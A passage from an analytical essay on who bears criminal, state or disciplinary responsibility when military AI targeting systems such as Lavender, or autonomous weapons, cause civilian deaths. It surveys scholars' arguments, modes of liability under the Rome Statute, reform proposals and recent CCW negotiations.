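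The last source is the time between design and harm. Engineers may finish their work years before a war begins, so they can hardly know which building the software will later misidentify. Matthias notes that a machine acting far from its creator may develop a fault that the creator discovers only much later. Old data can create the same problem without any AI. If the DIA listed the Minab building while it was still part of the naval base, the entry was correct at the time, and the fault lies with those who failed to update it.

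### Hard AI crimes

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) discusses cases in which an AI causes harm and there are "no practically or legally identifiable upstream criminal actors". Lawyers now call these hard AI crimes. "Practically" covers cases where someone may be guilty but investigators cannot find out who, and "legally" covers cases where a court could know what everyone did and still find no crime. *'Hard AI crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives the example of a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. These cases are also the main ground for proposals to punish the machine itself.

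Two of Coco's scenarios show the limits of what counts as a hard AI crime. In the first, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons will strike hospitals and shelters. This isn't a hard AI crime, because one person intended the result and brought it about. In the second, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The general is plainly to blame, but whether he is guilty of a war crime may depend on whether the applicable law punishes recklessness. The same strike could therefore be a hard AI crime in one court and an ordinary war crime in another.

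None of the strikes in Gaza or Iran is yet a clear example of AI leaving no one criminally responsible. The public doesn't know enough about what the people involved knew and did to say that none of them committed a crime.

### When a person approves each target

Sparrow conceded that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma "in the short-to-medium term", but he expected armies to abandon this requirement as combat became too fast for people. Human Rights Watch likewise excluded weapons whose operators can review and veto each strike. The two best-known statements of the argument therefore do not directly apply to Lavender, or to Maven where a person approves the target.

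When an officer approves each target, the claim that the machine chose it is much weaker, because the officer could have refused. But Matthias's idea of control also requires knowledge of the facts, and an officer who sees only a recommendation may know very little. Sparrow anticipated this problem with the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. He asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the marking is wrong. Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on autonomous weapons, raise the same concern about targeting recommendations, particularly because of automation bias.

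Matthias doubted that supervision could solve the problem, because people cannot usefully oversee a machine that has much more information than they do or works too fast for them. He gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, and remarked that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to check it.

This argument is only partly persuasive for Lavender. No officer could have reviewed the surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, but each had to examine only one person at a time. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the 20-second check was a practice that commanders could have changed, whereas a pilot with an enemy aircraft closing in cannot take more time. Superiors who choose to leave too little time for checking help cause the resulting ignorance and can fairly bear some blame for it. The law may still not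 punish them if they were only negligent. So for decision-support systems, the gap is often between blame and criminal guilt, which is narrower than the gap Matthias and Sparrow described. The problems of opacity and many hands remain, and the approving officer adds one more person to the chain.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some critics reject the premise that commanders lack control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, notes that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels. If the weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility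 for what it does.

Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that moral responsibility for deploying a weapon differs from guilt for a particular killing. A general may deserve blame for trusting poor software without having intended, or even expected, an attack on a school. This reply is sound as a point about criminal law, but it gives less support to Sparrow, whose argument requires that nobody can fairly be held responsible at all.

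*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent. On this view, if the weapon isn't really an agent, its behaviour comes from the people who made and used it, and if it is an agent, it can itself be held responsible. The obvious reply is Sparrow's example of child soldiers, who seem to make decisions without being fully responsible for them. It is much less clear that any existing weapon resembles a child in this respect.

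*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. That would give the public someone to blame, and it might make the office-holder more careful. It would not satisfy a criminal court, which needs proof of the accused's own conduct and state of mind. Consent would also weaken Sparrow's complaint about unfairness without removing it.

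In his 2022 article *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs asks gap theorists to say more precisely when gaps arise and why they matter. He considers two reasons for concern, bad consequences and violations of the principles of just conduct in war, and finds neither convincing. This is a serious challenge to Sparrow's first premise. Ordinary weapons also kill civilians through blameless mistakes, and few people conclude from this that artillery is impermissible. Sparrow can answer that such deaths are exceptions for artillery and would be typical for his robots, but that is a prediction about how the robots would behave.

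Human Rights Watch cites research that associates more certain punishment with fewer offences. A commander who expects to avoid punishment by blaming the software has less reason to check its output. The strength of this effect in an army at war is unknown.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, meaning the duty to prevent harm. Convicting an officer would address the culpability gap but might leave the other three open. The Pentagon could improve public accountability by publishing its Minab report, even if no one stood trial.

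## The view that existing law already reaches the people behind the machine

Many international criminal lawyers dispute the premise of the argument for a responsibility gap. In their view, even a sophisticated AI system is a thing that people use, and courts have long experience of deciding when the user of a weapon is guilty. Coco reports that this is the dominant position, and that lawyers class even the most advanced autonomous weapon as a means of warfare, like a rifle or a guided bomb. A court that agreed could judge an unlawful strike without any new legal concept, by asking who attacked and what that person knew and wanted.

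Supporters of this view argue that existing crimes and modes of liability cover what people do with AI. They do not claim that someone will be convicted whenever software contributes to civilian deaths, but they argue that any acquittal will rest on reasons that would apply equally to a strike without AI.

### Whose attack it is

Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever sends out an autonomous weapon directs the attack, even if an algorithm finds and selects the target. Sparrow, by contrast, assumed that the choice of target belongs to the weapon. Gaeta relies on criminal lawyers' division of the external side of an offence into an act, the circumstances that make the act criminal, and sometimes a result. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the act is directing an attack, and the civilian status of the people attacked is a circumstance. If the weapon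 malfunctions and hits a shelter, the malfunction explains how civilians became the object of the attack. The person who sent the weapon is still the attacker, as is someone who fires an artillery shell that lands in the wrong street.

Gaeta supports this reading with the Elements of Crimes, a document that helps ICC judges interpret the Rome Statute. It lists directing an attack and the civilian character of the attack's object as separate elements. If "directing" already meant aiming at civilians, listing both would serve little purpose.

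Other writers describe her position differently. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) presents her as an advocate of indirect perpetration, with the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, but she argues that the user attacks directly, so no intermediary is needed. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites her for the view that it is unclear whether the user performs the act. She raises that question in her article but concludes that the material act is "invariably" the user's.

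In her analysis, the opacity of AI is less of an obstacle for ICC prosecutors in one respect, because they do not have to trace how the software's output led to a death. The Rome Statute, unlike Additional Protocol I, punishes an attack on civilians even if nobody is hurt.

The wording of each crime also affects who counts as an attacker. Gaeta notes that "directing" an attack seems to include every step of the decision to attack, while "launching" one seems to cover only the use of force. If she is right, the staff who put the Minab school on a list of verified targets may have taken part in directing the attack. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack would more naturally apply to the commanders who authorised the missiles and the crews who fired them. For either charge, the prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind, which Gaeta thinks is the real difficulty.

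The people who build the software are harder to hold criminally liable. Gaeta argues that programmers usually cannot commit war crimes, because they work in peacetime without a particular war in mind. That argument would not apply to engineers like those in Unit 8200, who reportedly added AI to an audio tool during the war in Gaza. Gaeta also mentions a possible basis for prosecuting those who approve weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and a court might one day hold individuals criminally responsible for a serious failure to do so. She calls this a hypothesis that still needs to be explored.

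### Committing the crime directly

A direct perpetrator personally carries out all the material elements of a crime with the required state of mind. In Coco's Scenario 1, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data for an enemy's weapon so that it will strike hospitals and shelters and the enemy will lose international support. Coco thinks the specialist could be a direct perpetrator, because using the enemy's weapon this way is much like pulling a trigger.

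He assumes for this purpose that corrupting data can count as an "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and altering a dataset is not violent in itself. The prosecution would have to argue that the alteration is an attack because of the bombing it was meant to cause, as many lawyers already argue about cyber operations that kill people or destroy things.

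Greipl's doubt about deliberate crimes is that the user of a learning system may want a result without being sure enough that it will happen. That doubt is less serious here because it concerns crimes whose definition includes a consequence, and the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians does not require one. The specialist chose the data so that the enemy would bomb shelters, though he does not know which shelter it will bomb. Her doubt would matter more if the charge were murder as a crime against humanity, which requires a death.

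Scenario 2 is a harder case. A general under pressure to get results dismisses concerns about an autonomous weapon's record of mistaking civilians for fighters and deploys the weapon. Deploying it was his own act, and Coco concludes that he could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if the applicable law accepts recklessness, which the ICC might not.

Coco adds that a person can perpetrate a crime by omission. Suppose the general had no reason for concern at launch, but then watched the weapon attack one civilian building after another and deliberately let it continue. If he had a legal duty to stop it, his inaction could make him a perpetrator. This would help establish liability when a system leaves people little to do except supervise. The argument is less certain at the ICC, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission.

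### Acting through another person

Indirect perpetration covers someone who commits a crime by using another person as a tool. The usual example is a doctor who hands an unsuspecting nurse a syringe of poison. The person used may also be guilty. The tool may also be a whole organisation, if its leader can rely on subordinates to obey and can easily replace any who refuse. ICC judges borrowed this version from German legal theory and first explored it in 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

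Several scholars would put the AI system in the nurse's place. They can point out that Article 25(3)(a) does not require the other person to be guilty, and a weapon is never guilty. On this view, the general would have committed his crime through the weapon. Coco disagrees because an AI system is not a person. He writes that the doctrine exists for cases in which someone treats a human being like an instrument, whereas a weapon "is an instrument". He would call the general a direct perpetrator, but admits that the label matters little because the general would be a perpetrator either way.

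The choice may matter more for the specialist. His scenario involves other people, the enemy soldiers who deploy the weapon in good faith. If he acted through them, the prosecution would not have to show that corrupting data is itself an attack, because the soldiers carried out an attack in the ordinary sense. It would instead have to prove that he controlled the crime by deceiving them. Indirect perpetration therefore fits Scenario 1 rather well if the "other person" is the deceived soldier and not the machine.

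### Committing the crime together

Co-perpetrators divide the work of a crime among themselves. The ICC requires a common plan that, if carried out, is virtually certain to result in a crime. Each accused must make an essential contribution, meaning that the crime would not have happened if that person had withdrawn. Each must also have the state of mind the crime requires and know the facts that give them control over the crime.

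Neither of Coco's original scenarios meets this test, because the specialist and the general each act without partners in crime. He therefore changes the second so that a data analyst hides the weapon's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards, and the general authorises the strike, all intentionally working together. Coco would treat all three as co-perpetrators, even though only the general ordered the attack.

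In real military programmes, engineers and commanders usually share a plan to build and use a weapon, and nobody involved wants it to hit a school. They could still be liable as co-perpetrators, because the common plan need not have a crime as its goal. Thomas Lubanga's plan was to build an army that could control the Ituri region of Congo. The judges convicted him because carrying it out meant, in the ordinary course of events, recruiting children under 15. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a plan to bomb thousands of targets, relying on software with a known error rate, was virtually certain to result in attacks on civilians.

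The analogy is imperfect because Lubanga knew there were children in his army, while a commander may honestly believe that each target is military, even if she knows that some must be mistakes. Article 30 does not settle whether that knowledge is enough. It would also be hard to show that an engineer's contribution was essential, since the army could perhaps have hired someone else to do the same work.

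### Joint criminal enterprise

The ICTY developed a broader doctrine, joint criminal enterprise, from customary law. It requires a common criminal plan and a contribution to it that is significant but need not be essential. Under the doctrine's extended form, a member of the enterprise is also liable for crimes outside the plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying it out.

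The leading case concerns Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who belonged to an armed group that attacked the village of Jaskići to drive out its non-Serb inhabitants. Five men from the village died. Nobody proved that Tadić had killed them, but in 1999 the ICTY's appeals judges convicted him because he knew the operation was likely to lead to killings and willingly took that risk.

Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, breaks the extended form of joint criminal enterprise into five components and argues that it can reach developers in certain contexts. The doctrine is attractive because a developer rarely intends a particular unlawful strike but may well foresee one, and foresight can be enough for liability for crimes outside the common plan.

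The
doctrine is hard to apply in practice to a developer, who may have finished work years before the attack without sharing any criminal plan with the officers who later used the system, and who may argue that a learning system's mistakes were not foreseeable. Coco's main objection is that even the extended form requires somebody to commit the additional crime. Human beings killed the men of Jaskići, but an autonomous weapon that goes beyond the plan on its own commits no crime in law, so the members of the enterprise have no additional crime to answer for.

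Gaeta's analysis suggests a partial reply to Coco's objection. Suppose a general and an engineer agree to destroy a hospital with an autonomous weapon, and the weapon also destroys a school. On Gaeta's account, the attack on the school is the general's act, not the machine's. If the applicable law accepts recklessness, and the general knew of the risk to other buildings, he may have committed a second crime, and joint criminal enterprise could then extend liability for it to the engineer. If the law requires intent to attack the school, there is no second crime for which the engineer could share liability, and Coco's objection still holds.

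The doctrine is also of limited use in today's courts. The Rome Statute does not mention it, and ICC judges have avoided it. Scharf and Bazzy add that the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form, holding that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

### "Digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy propose a different way of using the existing rules. Courts would treat an AI decision-support system as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator" and convict the humans around it as accessories. (A companion idea, "digital subordinates", concerns command responsibility.) Judges could do this without giving AI legal personality and without a new treaty, which Scharf and Bazzy consider unlikely in the present political climate. They also report a fear among specialists that treaty negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

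Scharf and Bazzy rely on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Katanga. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal in a massacre at the village of Bogoro, but the court convicted him as an accessory under Article 25(3)(d), for contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose. He had supplied weapons to the attackers. Scharf and Bazzy compare his role with that of decision-support software, which makes killing possible without carrying it out. They argue that the same reasoning could apply to people who knowingly build, buy or rely on such software despite serious risks.

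The proposal responds to a real injustice. If the officers using Lavender rushed their checks because their superiors allowed or encouraged it, punishing only those officers would leave the people who set the procedure unpunished. Scharf and Bazzy also worry that a fault-based rule rewards developers and operators for not learning how their systems work.

The argument is weak, however, as an account of current law. Article 25(3)(d) refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose, and Coco doubts that it can easily apply where a system operates without coordinated human direction. The fighters whom Katanga armed meant to kill, but software has no such purpose for an accessory to know about. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who "should have known" what their contributions made possible, a lower standard than the aim or knowledge that the provision requires. If the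 officers and commanders meant to attack civilians, they would already form a group of persons, and the court would not need to count the software as a member. If they did not, calling the software a co-perpetrator would not supply the missing intent.

### Mistakes that nobody answers for now

All these routes lead to an acquittal if everyone involved honestly believed the target was military. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, does not think this problem is specific to AI. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics measure machines against an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and never panics. Psychological research shows that real people under fire do none of this reliably. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian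 law better than soldiers do.

He applies the same comparison to criminal responsibility. In the passages that Bo quotes, he notes that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be civilian. In a long war, a normally reliable cruise missile will probably malfunction at some point and kill civilians, and the person who fired it is not guilty unless he suspected that it might fail. Lawyers accept such cases as accidents of war. A responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons should therefore concern us only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use only human soldiers. He thinks it may well be smaller, because he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets.

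Heller's argument is a good answer to anyone who would ban a weapon merely because it sometimes kills without anyone being guilty. But it defends the use of AI and does not show that criminal law can hold its users liable. Heller in effect concedes that the law leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, and disputes only that AI makes this worse.

Whether existing law already reaches the people behind the machine depends on how one measures the gap in criminal liability. The figures below are invented. In them, soldiers hit the wrong target in 5 percent of strikes when they work alone and 3 percent when they use AI, and a smaller share of the errors involves a crime when they use AI than when they work alone.

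| | Soldiers alone | With AI | With AI and five times as many strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Strikes on the wrong target | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Of these, someone is guilty | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Of these, nobody is guilty | 45 | 29 | 145 |
| Share for which nobody is guilty | 90% | 97% | 97% |

With the same number of strikes, AI reduces the number of wrongful attacks for which nobody is guilty but increases their share of the total. Heller's argument depends on the number, which is surely the better measure for the people being bombed. A prosecutor who wants to deter carelessness may care more about the share. The last column is the most troubling for Heller's argument, because a more accurate system can still produce more unpunished errors if it lets an army attack more often. Kochavi's account of how much faster Israel's military came to produce targets suggests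 this could realistically happen.

### Whether human and machine error can be separated

Bo accepts that people make bad targeting decisions and that courts rarely punish them for it. She objects to treating that as inevitable, and she doubts that anyone can separate human error from machine error well enough to make the comparison Heller needs. Armies mostly combine people and machines instead of replacing one with the other. People label the training data, choose the features that mark someone as a suspected fighter and decide how to use the output. The output shapes what officers see and how quickly they decide. When such a combination bombs the wrong house, there may be no separate human error to compare with a machine error. Some human mistakes are "forced", meaning that earlier faults in the system made them unavoidable.

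The Minab strike may be an example, if Pentagon investigators did blame both old intelligence and overreliance on AI. Classifying it as only a human error or only a machine error would make little sense.

Bo also notes that militaries have not published statistics on human targeting errors to compare a machine against, and that an accuracy rate measured on one dataset may not hold in a new battle. She argues that distinction and proportionality require judging context as well as recognising objects.

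Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that his test is empirical and applies situation by situation. Under this test, a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of fighting. He thinks weapons may meet the test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close combat in dense cities. He agrees that Lavender and the Gospel give significant cause for concern, but says that whether such tools help or hinder human judgment is also an empirical question. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when the machine is right, the danger is that a person will wrongly overrule it.

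Heller is right that some comparisons are possible even when causes are mixed. Investigators could compare how many civilians are killed in similar operations by teams that use AI and teams that do not, without dividing the blame for any single strike. Bo's point about missing data is harder to answer, because Heller's prediction cannot be tested for now. Heller's remark about automation bias is also of little help to the officer at the screen, who cannot tell in advance which recommendations are wrong. The human check was meant to catch Lavender's mistakes, which may have been one name in ten.

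Bo's argument gives criminal courts more reason to be careful about whom they convict than to acquit. People who knowingly took part in a crime are not excused because other causes contributed to it. But she cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts that treat AI simply as a tool could make the same mistake with the analyst or commander nearest to the strike, and overlook those who set the thresholds and the pace. As the role of operators shrinks to supervision, she expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to act and on whether the accused could foresee the risk. When she wrote in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an attack with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

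## The view that the law must be changed or supplemented

Defenders of existing law accept that a commander who honestly mistakes a shelter for a command post commits no war crime. Reformers expect armies that use AI to make such mistakes too often, and with too little care, for existing law to be adequate. Some would make more people criminally liable by lowering the degree of fault a crime requires or adding an article to the Rome Statute. A few would punish the machine. Others think criminal law is the wrong tool and would rather make states pay compensation or make armies discipline their own members.

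No new crime could apply to the strikes on Gaza or Minab. Article 24 of the Rome Statute bars the ICC from convicting anyone for conduct before the relevant law entered into force, and most national systems have a similar rule. States could still agree to pay compensation for past strikes.

### A crime of reckless or negligent deployment

The most modest reform would create an offence based on the decision to use a system rather than on any particular strike. Under a recklessness standard, an officer would be guilty if she deployed a system knowing of a serious and unjustified risk that it would lead to attacks on civilians, while under a negligence standard it would be enough that she should have known of the risk. The general in Coco's second scenario, who deploys an autonomous weapon despite its record of mistaking civilians for fighters, would then be guilty of this offence even where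 the law on attacking civilians requires intent.

This would also avoid the question, which Article 30 leaves open, of whether a court should look at one strike or the whole series. The offence would suit people like the commanders who approved Lavender's list as a whole, who reportedly knew its error rate and had the power to demand a better check.

It is hard to decide which risks are unjustified, since every attack carries some. As Bo notes, data are missing, and without figures on how often human staff pick the wrong target, a court cannot easily call a 10 percent error rate unacceptable. Judges would also know how the strike had turned out, which makes almost any risk look worse. They could avoid part of this problem by judging the procedure instead of the error rate, asking whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, whether reviewers had enough time, and what commanders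 did when warnings arrived.

A recklessness standard also creates the incentive to stay ignorant that Scharf and Bazzy worry about, since an officer who doesn't read the test report lacks the awareness that the crime requires. A negligence standard removes that incentive, but it could expose a careless officer to the same charge as someone who ordered a massacre. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law avoids this problem in a related area. It has a separate offence for commanders who negligently fail to supervise subordinates, with a maximum of three years in prison. The offence applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, so it would not cover a machine's mistake, but a legislature could create a similar offence for negligently deploying AI systems.

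National law therefore seems a better place for such an offence than the Rome Statute, which deals with the most serious international crimes. The drawback is that an officer's own state would usually decide whether to prosecute.

### Guilt without fault

Strict liability would go further and relieve prosecutors of proving even negligence. Christine Carpenter (2025) proposes it for "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. Scharf and Bazzy, who oppose the idea, name two other works that support it: Mia Swart's *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes* (2023) and *A Taste of Armageddon* (2025) by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake.

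The term "ultrahazardous" comes from the law of civil damages. In the United States, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's cracked walls however careful it was, because care cannot remove the danger and the company chose to expose the neighbour to it for its own benefit. The same reasoning largely applies to an army that sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded city. Under strict liability, the prosecution would also not have to establish what a commander believed about software that she may not have understood.

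But the blasting company only pays money, while a convicted commander may go to prison as a war criminal. Criminal lawyers object that such punishment requires personal fault. The commander in the shelter strike would be guilty even in the version where hackers deceived her despite every check. Many countries have strict liability offences, for instance for selling unsafe food, but these mostly carry fines and little disgrace.

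Strict liability that applied only to AI could also make war more dangerous for civilians. In the invented figures used earlier to test Heller's argument, AI reduced the number of strikes on the wrong target from 50 to 30. If every AI error led to a conviction while most errors without AI went unpunished, an officer worried about prison would have good reason to switch the software off, and 20 more strikes would then hit the wrong target. An incentive to switch it off would protect civilians only if the software made more mistakes than the people it assisted.

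Most of these objections lose their force if an organisation bears the liability instead of a person. The subtitle of Swart's article, "Transcending the Individual in International Criminal Law", suggests this approach. The ICC could not apply such a rule without an amendment to its statute.

### A new article in the Rome Statute

In his 2024 book chapter *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Drones and Robots*, Tsilonis considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons well-intentioned but perhaps unrealistic. He wants "ground rules" for their use and a new Article 8 tris of the Rome Statute. Going by its proposed title, the article would cover liability for crimes already within the ICC's jurisdiction when people commit them using these weapons.

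The case for an amendment rests largely on fairness to the accused. Article 22 requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the existing rules by treating software as a co-perpetrator or a subordinate. Even if that stays within the letter of Article 22, a commander could fairly complain that she had no advance notice of the rule. A written article would give her that notice, and elected governments would have agreed to it.

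Amending the Statute is slow, though. If the member states cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them must vote for an amendment, and a change to the list of crimes binds only the members that then accept it. The member states adopted Article 8 bis, which defines the crime of aggression, in 2010, but the court could not use it until July 2018. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members. An article on autonomous weapons would also leave out decision-support systems, so it would not have covered Lavender or Maven where a person approved each target.

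### Punishing the machine

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, describes three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Under two of them, a programmer or user may be liable, either for committing a crime through a machine as if through an innocent person, or for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. Under the third, the machine itself is guilty. Hallevy argues that a program can meet the legal tests, since it can take in and process facts, which he counts as knowledge, and pursue a goal, which he counts as intent. A court could sentence it to deletion or to a period out of use.

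Abbott and Sarch, who described the cases now called hard AI crimes, take seriously the idea of convicting AI systems. Criminal courts in some countries already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. Convicting an AI system could publicly acknowledge that its victims were wronged, and the prospect of losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. Abbott and Sarch nevertheless advise against it. They worry, among other things, that treating machines as defendants could lead to demands to give them rights, and they think that modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, would achieve most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

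The comparison with corporations is especially weak in war. A fine costs a company's shareholders money, and they can replace its managers. Lavender has no money or shareholders, and an army ordered to delete it could train a similar system on the same data. Trying the software would also let the commanders who set its threshold shift blame to it, although their decisions are the ones a court might influence. There would be little reason to hold such a trial even if a program had an awareness that a court could condemn, which most scholars do not believe.

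### Making states answer for their weapons

A state can break international law without any of its officials being guilty of a crime. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no special problem for state responsibility. A commander who authorises a weapon acts for the state, so the state answers for the attack. She also considers weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, which do not yet exist. She suggests that lawyers could treat these weapons like organs of the state, as they treat soldiers, so that nobody would have to trace the attack to a particular human decision.

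Pacholska finds the real gap in the law on mistakes. She imagines a military base whose defensive system scans for armed people approaching. An armed group attacks a nearby village after dark, and the villagers flee across the fields towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The system marks them as a threat. They ignore lights and audio warnings, sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises the system to fire.

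Lawyers disagree about whether this breaches the principle of distinction. Some read the rule as objective, so that attacking civilians is a breach whatever the attacker believed. Others hold that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake would not be a breach. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading in practice, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which settled claims from the war between those countries. On that reading, the state may owe the villagers' families nothing. Pacholska blames humanitarian law and not AI, because the result would be the same if the sentries had spotted the villagers themselves.

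This dispute may not help the United States over Minab. Human Rights Watch found that it failed to take precautions, and that failure would make the state responsible even if the people who fired the missiles made an honest mistake. A mistake also has to be reasonable, which is hard to argue when the missiles hit a school that the UN mission called clearly identifiable.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed making states accountable for "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which courts award damages. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She argued that states should be accountable for such serious violations, just as tort law expanded during the Industrial Revolution to cover injuries from new machines.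 In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal so that states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war.

If an honest mistake is not a violation, the families of Pacholska's villagers might get nothing under the 2016 proposal, but the 2022 version would cover them without anyone having to settle the dispute over distinction. It would also apply equally to AI and human errors, so it would not encourage armies to use whichever method was less regulated.

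A rich state might treat dead civilians as an expense. The United States often paid only a few thousand dollars for a death in Iraq or Afghanistan, which would be unlikely to deter a general. Larger awards might, but they would give the states that bomb most the strongest reason not to join a war torts system. States already make voluntary payments without admitting responsibility, and Pacholska notes that they do so even after obvious violations. Victims also have few places to sue, since states are usually immune in foreign courts. Compensation paid by a state does not condemn anyone, so war torts would supplement criminal trials for deliberate attacks rather than replace them.

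### Discipline inside the armed forces

Armies can also act against their own members without a criminal trial. Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has overlooked this administrative accountability. An internal inquiry can examine an entire unit and its procedures, and commanders can then reprimand people, remove them from their posts or change the rules. They can discipline someone who was merely careless and act on many small failures that would not individually support a prosecution, so the approach suits the problem of many hands better than a trial.

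A military can discipline its members without charging them with a crime, as the United States did after its 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An aircraft crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found violations of the law of armed conflict, and 16 service members were disciplined, with measures including suspension and removal from command. None was charged, because the military concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the punishments inadequate and wanted an independent inquiry.

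After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a mistake that Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data, the Pentagon disciplined no one. Without an outside body to compel it, an army can choose whether to discipline anyone. It can also withhold its findings, as Central Command has done with those on Minab. Dickinson's approach would work much better if armies had to publish at least part of their investigations.

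### What states have accepted

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has turned its 2019 principle on accountability into more detailed draft commitments.

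The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, repeats that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, similar to what Dickinson wants. The draft says only that states "should" take other measures, such as giving operators training and interfaces they can understand. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. A weapon that complied would be much more predictable than the machines Matthias had in mind.

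The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the accountability principle in its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), but added that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. This is a fair criticism of the principle taken by itself. The principle stops a commander from simply blaming the machine, but it does not specify who is guilty or of what crime, and a state might satisfy "individual accountability" with a reprimand.

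A weapons treaty can also require states to impose criminal penalties. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, requires them for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The word "wilfully" would still exclude officers who were merely negligent.

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group of experts, told a preparatory meeting that the group's final report of September 2026 included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect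 the group's progress, but considered it good enough to serve as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

Turkey agreed to the report only on the understanding that its elements created no new legal obligations. The Turkish delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the word "must" referred only to duties each state already had. Other states may read the text differently, but Turkey's statement makes it harder to argue that the report proves a new rule of customary law.

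The next step was the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Many governments wanted it to order negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

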